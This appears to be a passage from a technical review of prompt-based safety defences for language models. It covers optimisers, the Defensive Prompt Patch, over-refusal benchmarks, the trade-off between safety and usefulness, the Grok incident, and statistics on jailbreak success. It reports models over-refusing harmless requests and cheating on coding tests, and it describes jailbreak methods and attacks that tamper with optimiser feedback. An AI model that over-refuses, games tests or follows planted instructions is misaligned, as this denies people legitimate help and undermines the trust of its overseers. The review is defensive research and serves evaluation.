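| Optimiser | Sentiment | Spelling | Animal categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseEvo | 0.94 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.41 | 0.96 / 0.48 |
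| APE | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.69 / 0.30 | 0.79 / 1.00 |
| PromptBreeder | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 1.00 / 0.96 |
| InstructZero | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.51 / 0.36 | 0.82 / 0.91 |
| SoS, equal weights | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

Safety had a clear cost only on the spelling task, and even there the developer had a choice. Another prompt in SoS's top five scored 0.69 on the task and 0.80 on safety. Compared with PhaseEvo, it gives up three points of task performance, or one or two questions on a test of 50, and almost doubles the safety score. With all the weight on task performance, SoS itself scored 0.71 and 0.44. (The paper's text defines the weight the other way round, but the scores make sense only on this reading.)

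The way SoS switched between objectives also mattered. On the animal task, the prompts found during the search had an average weighted score of 0.84 when SoS pursued each objective until progress stopped. The average was 0.52 when it switched after every edit, and 0.68 when it optimised the two objectives separately and then combined the results. On the easier sentiment task, the three approaches did equally well.

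The safety scores are hard to apply to a general chatbot. A model told to output only "positive" or "negative" can hardly explain how to commit fraud, and PromptBreeder reached a safety score of 1.00 on that task without any safety objective. SoS's standard suggestions to its safety critic include restricting the format of inputs and outputs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from narrower prompts, which a general assistant couldn't use.

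### Defensive Prompt Patch

In *Defensive Prompt Patch*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024) search for a readable suffix to place after every user message in a general chatbot. Like PAT, they score a suffix by how probable it makes a refusal of a harmful request and a normal answer to a harmless one, but they search with a genetic algorithm instead of gradients. A language model first writes variants of a starting sentence. The algorithm then replaces words with synonyms, swaps sentences between high-scoring candidates, and has the language model rewrite some of the candidates. The scoring requires the probabilities of whole replies, which many hosted models don't provide. They adapted the method from AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable jailbreaks.

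They used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests for the search, and tested the result on two models:

| Measure | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average ASR, no defence | 51.5% | 98.5% |
| Average ASR, with suffix | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Average ASR, with suffix and adaptive attacks | 15.9% | 46.9% |
| Win rate on general instructions, no defence | 81.4% | 90.3% |
| Win rate on general instructions, with suffix | 83.0% | 75.1% |

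The adaptive attacks aren't the same set as the others, so the rise in the third row is only a rough guide. On Mistral, though, PAIR and TAP, two attacks that repeatedly rewrite a request, succeeded on about 84% of requests when the attacker could query the protected model and on 4% or less when the attacker prepared the attacks without the suffix.

The suffix that appears not to reduce Llama-2's usefulness came from the best of three searches with different starting sentences. The suffixes from the other two had win rates of 74.6% and 70.7%. The average win rate across all three is about five points below the undefended model's, so a developer who ran the search once should expect some loss of usefulness.

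Xiong and colleagues describe their suffixes as interpretable. The one for Llama-2 is "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question", which doesn't mention safety. The one for Mistral is "Begin the reply with 'I'm sorry' if the client's query relates to defective components." Replacing words with synonyms may have turned a reference to harmful content into "defective components". Both suffixes are readable, but reading them doesn't explain why they stop jailbreaks. With the Mistral suffix, a spare-parts company's chatbot would probably also apologise to customers with ordinary complaints, and a test on general instructions might never reveal this.

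### MoMHa

MoMHa lets the rewriting model change more than the prompt. Mukherjee and Tanjim search over *harnesses*, the Python programs that build the prompt, decide how many calls to make to the model, and extract the final answer. The coding agent Claude Code reads earlier programs, their scores and a record of each model call, then makes one change. It might rewrite the prompt, add a call that checks the answer, or send easy questions down a shorter route. The search keeps the new program if it increases

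$$R = \text{accuracy} + \text{safety} - \lambda_t \cdot \text{tokens},$$

where $\lambda_t$ is set so that 1,000 extra tokens cancel out one percentage point of accuracy. The agent reads all three scores as well as $R$, so it can tell which of them an edit affected.

The main experiment covered seven task domains, including maths, coding and database queries, and three safety domains. Each domain had 50 examples for the search and 50 for testing. The search used about 100 evaluations per task domain and about 25 per safety domain, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model inside the program. Mukherjee and Tanjim then ran the finished programs on 12 models.

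The safety domains concern requests that are harmful only for certain users, such as a user with hepatitis asking to buy tequila. A matching set contains similar requests from users with no such condition. The safety score is the average of the refusal rate on the harmful requests and the compliance rate on the harmless ones. A program that refused either every request or none would score 0.5.

| System | What it searches over | Safety | Joint score |
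|---|---|---|---|
| MoMHa | Whole program | 0.781 | 0.482 |
| TextGrad | Prompt | 0.747 | 0.422 |
| GEPA | Prompt | 0.669 | 0.381 |
| Step-by-step reasoning prompt | Nothing | 0.642 | 0.328 |
| MIPROv2 | Prompt | 0.641 | 0.350 |
| APE | Prompt | 0.637 | 0.347 |
| OPRO | Prompt | 0.573 | 0.283 |
| MH | Whole program, for accuracy only | 0.569 | 0.305 |

TextGrad, like ProTeGi, uses written criticism. The joint score multiplies accuracy by safety and divides by the logarithm of the number of tokens. It uses a system's overall safety score in every domain, including maths and coding, which gives the safest system an advantage in all of them. MoMHa's accuracy averaged 0.539 on the task domains, compared with 0.542 for DSPy, a system that also adds worked examples to the prompt. DSPy used more than three times as many tokens as MoMHa.

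A second judge model agreed well with the first on the safety scores, so the scores don't seem to depend on one judge. However, the tests didn't include jailbreaks, so they don't show how well the prompts work against a determined attacker.

### How much of MoMHa's gain comes from the prompt

MH uses the same kind of search as MoMHa but optimises only accuracy, and Mukherjee and Tanjim attribute all of MoMHa's improvement over MH to the additional objectives. That can't be right for safety, because they never ran MH's search on the safety domains and used a standard starting program there instead. The rise from 0.569 to 0.781 is therefore the difference between that starting program and one improved by search.

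No experiment changes only the prompt and keeps the rest of the program fixed, so the gain can't be divided exactly between the two. The best available estimate comes from TextGrad, which edits only the prompt and reached 0.747. This suggests that better wording could account for about 0.18 of the 0.21 gain in safety. The prompt that MoMHa found is consistent with this, since it tells the model to check before answering whether the user's role or condition rules out the request. The paper also describes a separate call that classifies the user, but its printed example does the whole check in one prompt.

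Other parts of the program seem to matter more for coding and databases. For hard coding problems, MoMHa's program asks the model for a short analysis before the code, and it averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 25% for MH. Its database program labels each column with its type and checks complicated queries in a second call, which raised accuracy from 20% to 37%. An optimiser that edits only the prompt can't add a call or preprocess the input.

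Some of the safety gain may come from guidance that the coding agent received. Mukherjee and Tanjim supplied a safety guide for each domain, and the safety score fell to 0.716 without these guides. But when they emptied both the safety guide and the list of suggested strategies for one safety domain, the new search found a better program, with a joint score of 0.855 instead of 0.712. With so few searches, it's hard to separate the effect of the guides from luck.

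The error bars don't settle this either. Each one is the spread between models divided by the square root of about 600, the number of models multiplied by the number of examples. For variation between 12 models, the divisor should be the square root of 12, which would make the error bars about seven times as large. Even then, they would leave out the variation between searches.

### Optimising for task performance alone

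Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, tested whether optimising a prompt for quality alone makes GPT-4.1 answer more harmful requests, starting from "You are a helpful assistant." TextGrad revised the prompt 50 times, using ten harmful requests each time and a score for the quality of the answers. After each revision, Zhao and colleagues measured how many of 300 other harmful requests the model answered, with no jailbreak added. They report the worst of the 50 prompts:

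| Score optimised | Starting prompt | Worst later prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7% | 5% | −2 points |
| Helpfulness, from a different reward model | 8% | 24% | +16 points |
| Correctness | 8% | 27% | +18 points |

(The changes don't always match the rounded percentages.) Under the first score, the optimiser added instructions to refuse harmful requests right after the first batch. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this helpfulness score also rewards harmlessness, while the other two measure quality more narrowly. Optimising only for the task can therefore increase or reduce harm, depending on the score.

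Taking the worst of 50 prompts exaggerates the increase somewhat, but that alone can't explain a rise from about 24 to 81 requests. The bigger limitation is that every request used in the search was harmful, so optimising for correctness rewarded correct answers to harmful questions. A search on ordinary questions would probably have a weaker effect. Zhao and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

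The results from Sinha and colleagues, which involve ordinary tasks, show that task scores are a poor guide to safety. On the sentiment task, PhaseEvo and PromptBreeder produced prompts with almost the same task score (0.94 and 0.93) but safety scores of 0.63 and 1.00. The results include no unoptimised prompt, so they can't show whether optimisation made the model more or less safe.

### Tampered scores and feedback

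Falsified scores should lead an optimiser to a harmful prompt more reliably than accurate ones. Zhao and colleagues simulated an attacker who controls the source of the scores, such as an outside rating service. They told the optimiser to improve helpfulness but gave it scores that measured harmfulness. The largest rise in the share of harmful requests that GPT-4.1 answered was from 7% to 54%. With a different optimiser, the share rose by 45 percentage points. For GPT-5.1, it rose from 1% to 24%.

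An attacker may not need access to the scores. Some developers optimise prompts on messages from real users, and the rewriting model reads these messages alongside the feedback. In another experiment, the messages contained text that imitated feedback. The share of harmful requests answered rose by 0.23, whereas it fell by 0.02 when nobody tampered with the messages. When 90% of the messages came from a mostly harmless dataset, the share rose by 0.10.

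Zhao and colleagues reduced the damage by marking the beginning and end of each user message, so that the rewriting model could distinguish messages from genuine feedback. The markers cut the rise from 0.23 to 0.07, and the average helpfulness score during the search was the same as without tampering. The result comes from one run against an attack that didn't change in response to the defence, so it is only weak evidence about attackers who know about the markers.

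Developers should protect the scores and feedback as carefully as the system prompt, because anyone who can alter them can indirectly rewrite the prompt. Marking untrusted text helps, but developers also need a separate test of harmful output that uses different requests and a different judge from the optimiser's. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing several independent scores and investigating large disagreements, though they didn't test this.

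Someone should also read the final prompt before release. The worst prompts in the tampered runs contained instructions to ignore safety rules or minimise refusals, which a reviewer would probably notice. Reading is a weaker check on prompts like the two from Defensive Prompt Patch, whose wording gives little indication of their effect.

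## What harmlessness costs in usefulness: benchmarks and deployed systems

A prompt that makes a model safer can make it less useful in three ways. The model may refuse harmless requests, give worse answers to the requests it accepts, or spend more tokens and time on each answer. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects separately for 11 defences on six small open models from 2024. Four of the defences are prompts. Self-Reminder tells the model to behave responsibly, PriorityGoal tells it to put safety first, ICD shows it examples of safe replies, and Intention Analysis asks it to work out what the user wants before answering.

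A defence can preserve benchmark accuracy while making a model refuse far more ordinary requests. One of the other defences is a filter that blocks text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability, because many optimised attack strings look like gibberish. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with the filter stayed at 81% on school maths problems and didn't fall on any of three subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. But the share of ordinary user requests that got a full refusal rose from 1.6% to 42.9%. Exam questions are fluent text, so they probably pass the filter more easily than hurried chat messages. Zhang and colleagues recommend such simple filters as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, which is hard to reconcile with that refusal rate.

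Self-Reminder had nearly the opposite effect on the same model. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests to only 2.8%, but lowered accuracy on school maths to 48%.

Some of these falls in accuracy are too large to treat simply as lost ability. Intention Analysis lowered Mistral-7B's maths score from 55% to 1%, and PriorityGoal lowered Qwen2-7B's from 80% to 2%. On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, several defences left models with scores below 10%, about what guessing would give. An instruction about safety is unlikely to stop a model from doing arithmetic. The model may have written an analysis of the request, or a refusal, where the answer was supposed to be. If the text did contain the right answer, part of the loss comes from rigid scoring, which Hua and colleagues found to be common.

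A prompt usually adds little computation. A 300-token system prompt adds three million input tokens over 10,000 requests, but Zhang and colleagues found that delay and energy use depend mainly on how much the model writes. Self-Reminder, a prompt-based defence, changed output length only slightly. SmoothLLM, a defence that runs several altered copies of each input, increased delay and energy use on Llama-3.1-8B by more than 400%.

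### Testing for over-refusal

The usefulness figures for RPO and PAT come from MMLU and MT-Bench, general tests that contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model could therefore start refusing such requests without lowering its scores.

*TRACE* (2026), on a training method against attacks that unfold over several messages, shows how large this hidden loss of usefulness can be. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 5.5% of the safe prompts in XSTest, an over-refusal benchmark. At the weakest training setting it refused 12.2%, and multi-turn attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time on average. The strongest setting lowered the attack success rate to 23.6% but raised refusals of safe prompts to 47.5%. *TRACE* also reports results from two multiple-choice tests, but notes that they don't measure this kind of refusal.

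XSTest contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words in them and 200 unsafe prompts. (Zhang and colleagues swap these two numbers in their text, but their percentages fit only the counts given here.) An invented example of such a pair is "How do I shoot a flattering portrait?" and "How do I shoot my neighbour?" A model that reacts only to the verb will refuse both. XSTest includes the unsafe prompts because a model that never refused anything would otherwise get a perfect score.

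OR-Bench, from 2024, uses a language model to rewrite harmful requests into safe ones that still sound harmful, and other models to discard the rewrites that fail. It contains about 80,000 of these safe prompts, a hard subset of them that several models had refused, and a separate set of toxic requests. *Can We Prompt Our Way to Safety* compares system prompts on two 8-billion-parameter models, using MMLU-Pro and samples from all three parts of OR-Bench. A good system prompt should produce few refusals on both sets of safe prompts, many on the toxic requests, and no loss of accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

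The older sets have become too easy for the best models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that six recent models, including Claude Opus 5, refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts. That is one to seven prompts, too few to show much difference between two system prompts. The same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the newer FalseReject set. A developer who searches for prompts on a current model would learn more from FalseReject, but its prompts are meant to provoke refusals, so its rates greatly overstate what ordinary users experience.

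*AOR-Bench* (2026) extends these tests to speech. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of spoken requests that sounded harmful but weren't. Over-refusal fell on average when the model also received a written description of the background, and it varied with the system prompt.

Real requests from a specialised group can be as difficult as artificial ones. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer networks. Models refused 12.2% of the requests, although every one had a legitimate purpose. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. A security company and a recipe website could therefore have very different rates of over-refusal with the same system prompt.

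Refusal rates also vary by subject, so an average across subjects can hide large differences. According to *Section 8*, part of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model refused 0.01% of benign requests about disordered eating but 13.5% of requests in a test of political even-handedness.

### What counts as a refusal

Most over-refusal scores are yes-or-no, but *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a five-point scale for a judge model. The scale runs from a direct answer (1), through a hedged or partial answer (2), a plain refusal (3) and a refusal that cites policy (4), to a refusal that scolds the user or rejects even safe related requests (5).

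Refusals may also come from the provider's filters instead of the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* distinguishes the two. On OR-Bench's hard subset, a filter blocked 17.4% of prompts to Opus 5 and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so about three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the filter. A developer who rewrote the system prompt to reduce the 23.6% total could probably affect only the model's own refusals, and should count them separately from the filter's blocks.

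### Drawing and reading a Pareto frontier

To compare system prompts fairly, a developer runs each one on the same model with the same requests and the same judge. The developer then plots each prompt on a graph, with the share of harmful requests answered on one axis and the share of harmless requests refused on the other. Lower is better on both. The developer removes a prompt if another is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The remaining prompts form the Pareto frontier.

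Zhang and colleagues' results for Mistral-7B are an example. The first two columns come from XSTest, without jailbreaks, and the last two show accuracy.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests answered | Safe requests refused | School maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 0.4% | 55% | 51% |
| Self-Reminder | 27.8% | 0.8% | 54% | 51% |
| ICD | 35.0% | 2.4% | 54% | 53% |
| Intention Analysis | 14.0% | 5.2% | 1% | 34% |
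| PriorityGoal | 10.6% | 6.0% | 48% | 37% |

(The second column counts only full refusals. The paper also gives partial refusals, but for some models these seem to include the full ones, since the two figures sometimes add up to more than 100%.)

Using no prompt is better than ICD on both of the first two measures, so the frontier consists of the other four options. Self-Reminder is on it only because of a difference of 0.2 percentage points in unsafe answers, which is less than one request in 200. Intention Analysis and PriorityGoal differ by about seven unsafe requests and two safe ones, so another test could easily reverse their order on either measure. Results this close should count as ties unless repeated tests show a consistent difference.

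Adding measures puts more methods on the frontier. ICD returns to it when instruction-following is included, because it has the highest score on that measure. Intention Analysis scores only 1% in maths but stays on the frontier when maths is included, because it refused two fewer safe requests than PriorityGoal. Being on the frontier is therefore a weak reason to choose a method, especially when there are many measures.

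The frontier also doesn't rank the prompts on it. With PriorityGoal, the model is less useful than with no prompt, but it answers far fewer unsafe requests. To rank the prompts, the developer needs either a limit on harm or a weight for harm relative to usefulness. With a limit of 15%, only Intention Analysis and PriorityGoal qualify, and the developer can then compare their usefulness. Likewise, CRISP's pass rates for harmless text mean little without their corresponding limits on missed attacks.

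### How many attacks there are

The usefulness lost in preventing harm depends on how common malicious requests are. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. With prompt P, it complies with 40% of the malicious requests and refuses 1% of the harmless ones. With prompt Q, it complies with 5% of the malicious requests and refuses 5% of the harmless ones.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
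| Attacks missed, out of 100 | 40 | 5 |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 9,900 | 99 | 495 |
| Share of all refusals that stop an attack | 38% | 16% |

Q stops 35 more attacks and refuses 396 more harmless requests, about 11 for each extra attack stopped. In general, if a share $\pi$ of requests is malicious, $M$ is the rate of missed attacks and $F$ the rate of mistaken refusals, the number of extra mistaken refusals for each extra attack stopped is

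$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,(F_Q - F_P)}{\pi\,(M_P - M_Q)}.$$

There would be about one mistaken refusal for each malicious request stopped if 10% of requests were malicious, and 114 if only 0.1% were. Eleven mistaken refusals may be acceptable to stop one person from getting help with a weapon, but not to prevent one rude joke.

None of this shows up in a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, where P would handle 79.5% correctly and Q 95%. On the chatbot's actual requests, P handles 98.6% correctly and Q still handles 95%. Any score that averages the two rates equally, as MoMHa's safety score does, will rank Q higher whatever the mix of requests. Plain accuracy on real traffic has the opposite fault, because it counts a missed attack as no worse than a mistaken refusal.

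The choice of harmless test requests matters just as much. With Mistral's XSTest figures and 1% malicious traffic, switching from no prompt to PriorityGoal would lead the model to refuse about 32 more harmless requests for each extra unsafe request refused. But Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary requests from the Open Assistant dataset, where PriorityGoal reduced full refusals from 2.0% to zero. On those figures, PriorityGoal would improve safety without increasing refusals of harmless requests, although it would still reduce accuracy. A developer can find out which figures apply only by sampling harmless requests from the product's own users.

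A developer could also mix two prompts. If 43% of users got Q and the rest got P, the system would miss 25% of attacks and refuse 2.7% of harmless requests. If a search then found a prompt R that missed 25% and refused 4%, R would be on the frontier, since P misses more attacks and Q refuses more harmless requests, but the mixture would be better than R. The mixture works only if attackers can't choose which prompt they get, and an attacker who could open several accounts would soon find P.

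### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

By definition, a prompt on the frontier can't be changed to reduce harmful output without also reducing usefulness. Researchers disagree about whether the best available methods already reach the frontier or whether a better method could improve both harmlessness and usefulness.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of a persistent trade-off between safety and helpfulness, though it studies training rather than prompts. Plaut further trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters as agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Most of the 144 tasks were legitimate but easy to do dangerously. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying by how much. Before safety training, one model guessed the new dose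 and scored 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

Plaut trained the models on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one after the other in both orders, and on both at once. Changes in the two scores moved in opposite directions and fell close to a straight line, which accounted for 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on both at once only produced another point on that line. After later training on helpfulness, 84% of the safety gains remained.

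The scoring doesn't force this result, since an agent that looks up the missing information before acting can get full marks on both scales. The two scores were also almost unrelated across individual attempts in the training data ($R^2$ of 0.01). Some existing models did well on both. GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, compared with 2.25 and 1.39 for Llama 3.1 8B. In Plaut's table for one of his two evaluators, the correlation between the scores is about 0.4 across all 28 untrained models and variants. The line therefore seems to describe what this training method did to these four models. Plaut tested one benchmark and one training method, and he lists several possible explanations for the result, including too little data for the joint training.

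*MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) also reports a correlation of −0.57 between completing tasks under attack and resisting the attacks. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because an agent that refuses a compromised task can't complete it unless there is another way to do so.

Several experiments from earlier sections improved both harmlessness and usefulness. DRO's learned vectors beat a written safety prompt on both measures, and one of CRISP's certified prompts beat an ordinary optimiser's prompt on both.

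In all these successes, the starting point had obvious room for improvement. A hand-written prompt can make a model both less safe and less useful. With Self-Reminder, Phi-3.5-mini answered slightly more unsafe requests than without it (33.5% compared with 31.5%) and refused more safe ones (3.2% compared with 0.8%). A search can fix a prompt like that without making the model less useful, but that doesn't mean a second search, starting from the improved prompt, could do the same.

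*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) shows both patterns. Its training method improved the frontier between harmlessness and usefulness, cutting attack success on one benchmark from 84.6% to 9.7% with less over-refusal than other training data produced. Replacing the harmless training examples with ones that resembled the harmful data less then moved the model along that frontier, with fewer successful attacks but more refusals.

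Another option is to apply the defence only when a detector finds signs of an attack. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests this with a defence that changes a model's internal activity. On two of its models, the detector responded to every jailbroken request and to none of 100 harmless ones, so over-refusal did not change, remaining at 32% on one model and 3% on the other. A developer could also add a defensive prompt only when a detector finds signs of an attack. But no false alarms in 100 requests is consistent with a true rate of 3%, which would mean nearly 300 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless requests in the example above.

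### Safety instructions in system cards

Companies publish system cards, or model cards, that report safety tests on new models. A few of these tests compare the same model with and without an instruction. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that warning the model about jailbreaks greatly reduced the attack success rate. The card also reports that the model answered harmful requests at rates at or near zero, but judging the model's usefulness also requires a rate for harmless requests. Anthropic has reported results for harmful and harmless requests separately in a system card.

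A 2026 comparison tested instructions against cheating on programming tasks, which is similar to testing instructions against harmful text. Testers gave models coding problems with no honest solution and counted how often they cheated to pass the tests. According to *Section 4a* of the unofficial summary, an instruction not to cheat lowered the rate from 37.5% to 20.0% for Mythos Preview, but only from 45.0% to 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Similar instructions can evidently have very different effects on two models from one company. The test can't show how much the instruction reduces a model's usefulness, because none of the problems could be solved honestly.

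### Llama 2's default system prompt

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 with a cautious default system prompt. The prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible "while being safe", and ruled out "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal content". *Update the prompt template to match the Meta provided Llama 2 prompt*, by clayp, copied the wording for users of the site Hugging Face.

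Complaints came quickly. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a post from the time of the release, dismissed a claimed false refusal rate of 0.05% as "clearly very false". Meta then stopped using the prompt by default but kept it as an optional example. In a notice in the *Llama 2* code repository, the company said it had received feedback from users and wanted to reduce false refusals, which could result from "overly broad instructions to be cautious". A longer version of the notice, mirrored on the code-sharing site OpenI, advises developers to keep using separate classifiers to catch unsafe output.

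The notice mentions "evaluation and analysis" but gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how many refusals the prompt caused or how much harmful output it prevented. People who had been refused were also more likely to write in than people who hadn't noticed anything. Zheng and colleagues changed only the prompt, and the model refused more harmless questions with the official one. That supports Meta's explanation, though the questions came from GPT-3.5 and not from Llama 2's users.

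Meta later recommended a conversational system prompt for the opposite purpose, to reduce false refusals and "preachy" language, in its guidance for Llama 4, which is copied in *Suggested System Prompt*.

### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X. The company's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had mistakenly added old instructions to the chatbot's input. xAI disabled the chatbot on X about 16 hours later.

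The company's engineers then ran ablations, removing parts of the instructions to find out which ones mattered, and blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to echo hateful posts in the same thread. None of them is an instruction to produce hate speech, and a prompt optimiser that scored only engagement could plausibly have kept all three.

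An ablation is much better evidence of cause than the timing of an incident, because it compares the same model on the same posts. But xAI's statement gives no rates, sample sizes or examples, so it's unclear whether one line was enough or whether the three were harmful only in combination with the other instructions. According to the full thread, which an unofficial page reposted as xAI's *Groks instructies* (2025), no other service using a Grok model was affected. This suggests that the instructions were the cause rather than the model, but those services may not have been answering hostile threads on X, so their inputs may have differed as well as their instructions. In the thread, xAI also mentions an increase in abusive use before the shutdown.

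Outsiders couldn't check the account against xAI's published prompts. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in their history. PolitiFact reported that xAI had also changed the published prompt a few days earlier, over the 4 July weekend. Because the instructions changed twice in one week, the dates alone can't show which change mattered. xAI says it normally tests the system prompt before release, but the old instructions came in through a separate piece of code. A safety test therefore has to use the complete text that the model receives in the product.

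The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a later, more controlled test, in which Times reporters ran Grok with its past system prompts through the API and asked the same 41 political questions under each. In one example, under the May prompt Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent, but it gave an answer under the July prompt. Because the questions were the same, a change in what users were asking can't explain the different answers. Using the API also left out the surrounding posts that xAI blamed for much of the hate speech.

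## Testing a selected prompt against varied and adaptive attacks

The instructions behind Grok's posts apparently bypassed xAI's usual safety tests. A prompt that has passed its tests can also fail after release, because attackers may try something that the tests left out. A developer can reduce this risk by testing the prompt under increasingly unfamiliar conditions:

| Test | What a low attack success rate (ASR) would show |
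|---|---|
| New requests with attacks used in the search | The prompt hasn't just fitted the requests in the search |
| Reworded requests | The protection doesn't depend on particular words |
| Kinds of attack absent from the search | The protection extends to some other attacks |
| Other languages and longer conversations | The protection survives inputs unlike those in the search |
| Other models | The prompt might still work after a model update |
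| Attackers who adapt to the prompt | The prompt withstood these attackers, with the access and number of tries they had |

The order is only approximate, since a strong jailbreak prepared in advance can do more damage than a weak attacker who adapts.

To test new kinds of attack, the developer should leave a whole family of attacks out of the search, not just a few examples, because two optimised attack strings resemble each other much more than either resembles a role-play scenario. The choice of family also matters. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured how eight models responded to 11 attacks. Role-play and template attacks got unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for attacks that encoded the request or slightly altered its text. A developer who held out only encoded requests would probably underestimate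 the danger from new attacks.

A low ASR in another language may only mean that the model didn't understand the request well. Maple and colleagues raise the same possibility for encoded requests. If a model can't follow the encoding, its reply will be harmless whatever the system prompt, but a more capable model might understand and answer the request. The developer can check for this by translating or encoding harmless requests in the same way. If the model answers those well and refuses the harmful ones, the safeguards are probably responsible for the low ASR.

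An attacker can build up to a harmful request over several messages, so it makes sense to count the whole conversation as one trial, which fails if any reply is harmful. Every prompt under test should face the same number of messages, because a longer conversation gives the attacker more chances.

Results on one model poorly predict results on another. In tests by Maple and colleagues, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses by about 21 percentage points on average for three smaller models, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. The developer therefore has to repeat the tests after changing the model, as with a certificate.

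### Benchmarks from 2024 and 2026

The standard test sets from 2024 are HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and Zhou and colleagues tested RPO on both. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) collected 510 harmful requests for *HarmBench*, 400 of them text only, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack or defence was effective in every case. Developers can use 100 of the requests for development, but must not tune an attack or defence on the other 410, which are kept for the final test. HarmBench also fixes the length of responses, because under older scoring methods a change in length alone could change the ASR by up to 30%.

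In HarmBench, the model always picks its most probable next token, so the same input always gets the same response. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often a model would fail if a user kept asking for another answer.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains a smaller set of 100 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, one harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, and the harmless one asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A developer can therefore measure harmful output and over-refusal on the same topics. The benchmark also stores the text of successful attacks so that other researchers can rerun them.

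Researchers still used both sets in 2026, but public tests become less informative with age because developers can train models on them. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, therefore keeps its attacks secret. Its benchmark, released in October 2026, sends 264 harmful requests to each model, first as they are and then inside jailbreaks. Across the eight models tested, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. For requests about violent crime, it rose from 1.6% to 16.7%, so testing only plain requests would have missed most of the unsafe responses in that category.

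Maple and colleagues chose requests that had already got an unsafe response from at least two of 12 models and a safe response from most of the others, so the 11.1% doesn't estimate how often these models produce harmful output in ordinary use. The benchmark also covers only single text messages. Because the attacks are secret, a developer can't simply run them on a new system prompt.

### What a result of 0% shows

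If none of 100 independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/100} \approx 2.95\%$ at 95% confidence, by the Clopper–Pearson bound used for CRISP. For $n$ independent trials without a success, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$. It takes 299 trials without a success to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. GCG's 0% success rate against RPO on Vicuna, measured on 100 requests, is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

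As with calibration data, several jailbreaks of the same request may provide little more information than one trial. If ten jailbreaks on each of ten requests all fail, the upper limit could therefore be about 26%, as it would be for ten trials.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds on request $i$. If the attempts are independent, the share of $m$ requests that get at least one harmful response in $K$ attempts is, on average,

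$$\mathrm{ASR@}K = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[1-(1-q_i)^K\big].$$

The result depends heavily on how $q_i$ varies between requests. In each row of this table, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average:

| Chance of success on each request | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| Varied, mostly near zero | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% |
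| 100% on one request in 100, zero on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

(The middle row uses a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9. About two-thirds of the requests have a chance below 0.1%, and about 2% have a chance above 10%.)

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these cases, so the developer has to make several attempts on each request and record which requests succeeded. With ten attempts on each of 100 requests, all three cases would produce about ten successes in total. In the top row these would be spread over nine or ten requests, while in the bottom row they would all come from one.

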